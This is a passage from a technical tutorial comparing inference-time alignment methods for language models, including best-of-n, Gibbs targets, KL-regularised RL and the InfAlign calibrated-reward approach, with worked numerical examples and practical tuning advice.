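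$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^2} \approx 27\%$$

Weighting finished episodes by $e^{r}$ gives a different answer. The gamble has a weight of $0.1e^{10} + 0.9 \approx 2{,}200$, compared with $e^2 \approx 7.4$ for the safe action, so over 99% of the weight goes to gambling. Best-of-n has the same fault, since the best of 50 episodes is a winning gamble about 92% of the time, and a model trained to imitate these episodes would learn to gamble. When an agent's actions have random outcomes, selecting good episodes cannot replace KL-regularised reinforcement learning unless the selection averages reward over those outcomes.

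### Three changes to the reward and the responses

Some changes to a reward or a list of responses look harmless but may still affect a method's results. The table shows the total probability of D and all its paraphrases in the four-response example with its original rewards.

The last column replaces the reward with the calibrated reward from *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024). A response's calibrated reward is its win rate against the reference model, counting a tie as half a win. The values are 0.25, 0.65, 0.875 and 0.975 for A, B, C and D.

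| | Argmax | Best-of-4 | Gibbs, α = 1 | Gibbs with calibrated reward, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 100% | 18.5% | 29.3% | 19.2% |
| Rewards multiplied by ten | 100% | 18.5% | 99.99% | 19.2% |
| Square root of each reward | 100% | 18.5% | 12.8% | 19.2% |
| D split into 100 paraphrases | 100% | 18.5% | 29.3% | 19.2% |

Multiplying the rewards by ten changes D's Gibbs weight from $0.05e^{3}$ to $0.05e^{30}$, and dividing $\alpha$ by ten restores the original target. A developer who switches to a reward model with a different scale therefore has to choose $\alpha$ again. But the target should change if the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, because a lead of ten points instead of one then means that people prefer the better response 99.995% of the time instead of 73%.

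Taking square roots keeps the order of the rewards but shrinks the gaps at the top, so the most likely response under the Gibbs target changes from C to B. The argmax target and best-of-n do not change, since both depend only on the order. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the calibrated reward also does not change under any strictly increasing transformation, so the last column stays constant.

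Best-of-n ignores the gaps between scores, which protects a developer who trusts only their order but is a defect when the reward correctly measures rare disasters. Suppose a fault in the reward model raises D's score from 3 to 1,000. Best-of-4 still returns D only 18.5% of the time, while the Gibbs target almost always returns D. Suppose instead that A deletes the user's files and correctly scores −1,000. Best-of-4 still returns A 6.3% of the time, as it did when A scored 0, while the Gibbs target almost never returns it.

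In the paraphrase test, each of the 100 versions of D has a reference probability of 0.0005 and a reward of 3. Their total Gibbs weight is $100 \times 0.0005\,e^3$, the same as the weight of D before it was split. Best-of-4 still returns some version of D with probability $1 - 0.95^4$, and the argmax target still puts all its probability on the versions of D.

Two related methods fail this test. A search for the highest log-probability plus reward originally chooses C, which scores 0.10 against D's 0.00. If C is split into two equally likely wordings, each scores only $\ln 0.075 + 2 \approx -0.59$, and the search chooses D. An entropy bonus with no reference model instead favours answers with more wordings. At $\alpha = 1$ it gives A a probability of 3%, but splitting A into 100 wordings raises their total to 77%. Anyone who wants varied ideas would consider this a defect, though someone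 who wants varied wording might not.

The argmax target passes only because all paraphrases have exactly the same reward. Suppose C has 100 wordings, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.5 to each. The best of them will score about 3.25 on average, above D's correct score of 3. Under the Gibbs target at $\alpha = 1$, the errors multiply C's expected weight by only $e^{0.125} \approx 1.13$, however many wordings there are. With a noisy reward, searching harder for the maximum favours answers that can be phrased in many ways.

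### Choices by situation

These are starting points for five common situations. In the first row, $p$ is the probability that one response passes.

| Situation | Target | Method | Cost per request | Setting to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, reliable checker | Argmax | Draw until a response passes | About $1/p$ responses | Largest allowed n |
| One answer, learned reward | Part of the way to argmax | Best-of-n | n responses and n scores | n |
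| Many varied answers | Gibbs | Soft best-of-n, with new draws for each answer | n responses and n scores per answer | α |
| Model served to many users | Gibbs | KL-regularised RL or DPO | One response, after training | α, through β = 1/α |
| No access to weights | Gibbs | Soft best-of-n, or QAlign if the API can continue a text | n responses and n scores, or a chain of revisions | α |

A developer with a reliable checker has no reason to return a response that fails. If 10% of responses pass, drawing up to 44 and stopping at the first that passes succeeds 99% of the time and takes about ten draws on average. If only one in a million passes, the developer needs a better model or a more directed search.

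The choice of $n$ needs more care with a learned reward, because extra draws can make the answer worse. To tune $n$, a developer can generate 64 responses to each validation question and use the same pool to test every $n$ up to 64. This requires trustworthy labels for the responses that the reward model might select. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a gain of one or two points is weak evidence for a larger $n$. If responses end in a definite answer, weighted voting is also worth testing, with $\alpha$ as the setting to tune.

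The Gibbs target is suitable for generating many varied responses if the reference model already produces the right kind of variety. If it doesn't, the developer should change the reward or train the model to write a varied set. Returning the ten highest-scoring responses from one pool takes less compute than drawing a new pool for each, but the ten may be nearly identical.

For a model with many users, the main consideration is whether to spend compute on training or on each request. RobertKirk, in *All of RobertKirk's Comments + Replies*, compares reinforcement learning, which uses compute in advance and then needs only one generation per answer, with rejection sampling, which needs no further training once there is a reward model but uses much more compute for each answer. Suppose training takes as much compute as generating 10 million responses. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses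 per request, so training uses less compute overall after about 670,000 requests. This calculation ignores any difference in quality, and a trained model may not reach its target. Before training, the developer can compare values of $\alpha$ by mixing the outputs of existing models.

When the weights are unavailable, the reference model is the provider's model, including any alignment training it has already had. Soft best-of-n is convenient in this case because $\alpha$ sets the target, so $n$ can be chosen to fit the budget. If a reliable checker is available, the method in the first row also works through an API.

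### Stacking methods

Developers often combine these methods, for example by training with a KL penalty and then using best-of-n. The combined effect can be much larger than one would expect from either step alone. In the four-response example, we can apply best-of-4 to the Gibbs target at $\alpha = 1$.

| | Probability of D | Expected reward | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
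| Best-of-4 alone | 18.5% | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| Gibbs target alone | 29.3% | 1.76 | 0.53 |
| Best-of-4 on the Gibbs target | 75.0% | 2.73 | 2.07 |

The two divergences add up to 1.10 nats, but the combination moves the output 2.07 nats from the reference model. If D is the fluent answer with invented sources and a true quality of −3, the expected true quality is 0.60 for best-of-4 alone, 0.01 for the Gibbs target alone, and −1.77 for the combination. A developer who tuned $\alpha$ and $n$ separately and found each acceptable could still over-optimise badly, so the two settings need to be tuned together, on the final output.

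Stacking also changes what training should aim for. Best-of-n already removes most poor responses, so the model's training should concentrate on producing a few very good ones. Balashankar and colleagues formalise this for a known inference procedure $\mathcal{T}$. They apply $\mathcal{T}$ to both the trained model and the reference model, measure how often the trained model wins, and maximise

$$W^{\mathcal{T}}(\pi \succ \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

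They prove that ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement learning can solve this problem if we replace the reward with a suitable transformed reward. At the optimum, a response's transformed reward is the rate at which the final win rate rises as the model gives that response more probability. The solution is therefore still a Gibbs target, but with a reward designed for the procedure.

For best-of-n, the transformed reward depends only on a response's calibrated reward $u$, assuming continuous rewards. Its slope is

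$$n^2\,\bigl(u\,G(u)\bigr)^{n-1}$$

where $G(u)$ is the trained model's probability of giving a response with a calibrated reward below $u$. Under a strong penalty, the trained model is close to the reference model and $G(u) \approx u$. For $n = 4$ the slope is then $16u^6$, and less than 1% of the total increase in reward occurs below the median. This is almost the opposite of the reward $\ln u$, for which best-of-n is the optimum and which rises most steeply for poor responses. A model trained with $\ln u$ would spend much of its KL divergence avoiding responses that the later selection would discard anyway.

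The opposite case is an attacker who repeats a harmful request and keeps the worst response. Training then has to remove the worst responses, so the transformed reward is steepest for the lowest-reward responses.

The practical recipe, InfAlign-CTRL, has three steps:

1. Draw 100 reference responses to each training prompt and use them to estimate the calibrated reward $u$.
2. Transform it. For best-of-4, $e^{10u}$ is almost as good as the calculated optimum. For an attacker who keeps the worst of four, $-e^{-10u}$ works nearly as well as the optimum.
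3. Train with PPO and a KL penalty, using the transformed reward.

Balashankar and colleagues tested this on PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, with scores from a separate reward model based on the larger PaLM-2 M. Compared with the strongest existing method, the best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher for helpful dialogue and up to 8% higher for summarisation. For harmlessness, the win rate when an attacker keeps the worst response was up to 5% higher. Some of these gains may come from calibration, which on its own improved the ordinary win rate on both dialogue tasks. The judge agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time, so the effect on real users is less certain.

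The developer doesn't need to know $n$ exactly. The transformation $e^{5u}$ worked better for best-of-2 and $e^{10u}$ for best-of-4, but both beat the existing methods at 2, 4 and 32 draws.

However, calibrating with 100 responses for each of the 44,000 examples in the helpfulness training data would require 4.4 million responses. Calibration is also imprecise for the highest-reward responses, which matter most for best-of-n, because every response that beats all 100 reference samples gets the same score. With 100 samples, the paper's bound allows errors of up to 14 percentile points at 95% confidence, enough to change $e^{10u}$ by a factor of nearly four.

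*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) also treats an inference procedure as a map from one distribution to another. Its framework covers soft best-of-n, majority voting and Markov chain methods such as the one QAlign uses.

The penalty in InfAlign applies to the trained model before the inference procedure, so it does not directly limit how far the final output moves from the reference model. When the reward is a proxy, a developer using InfAlign still has to choose $\beta$ by checking the true quality of the responses users will receive.
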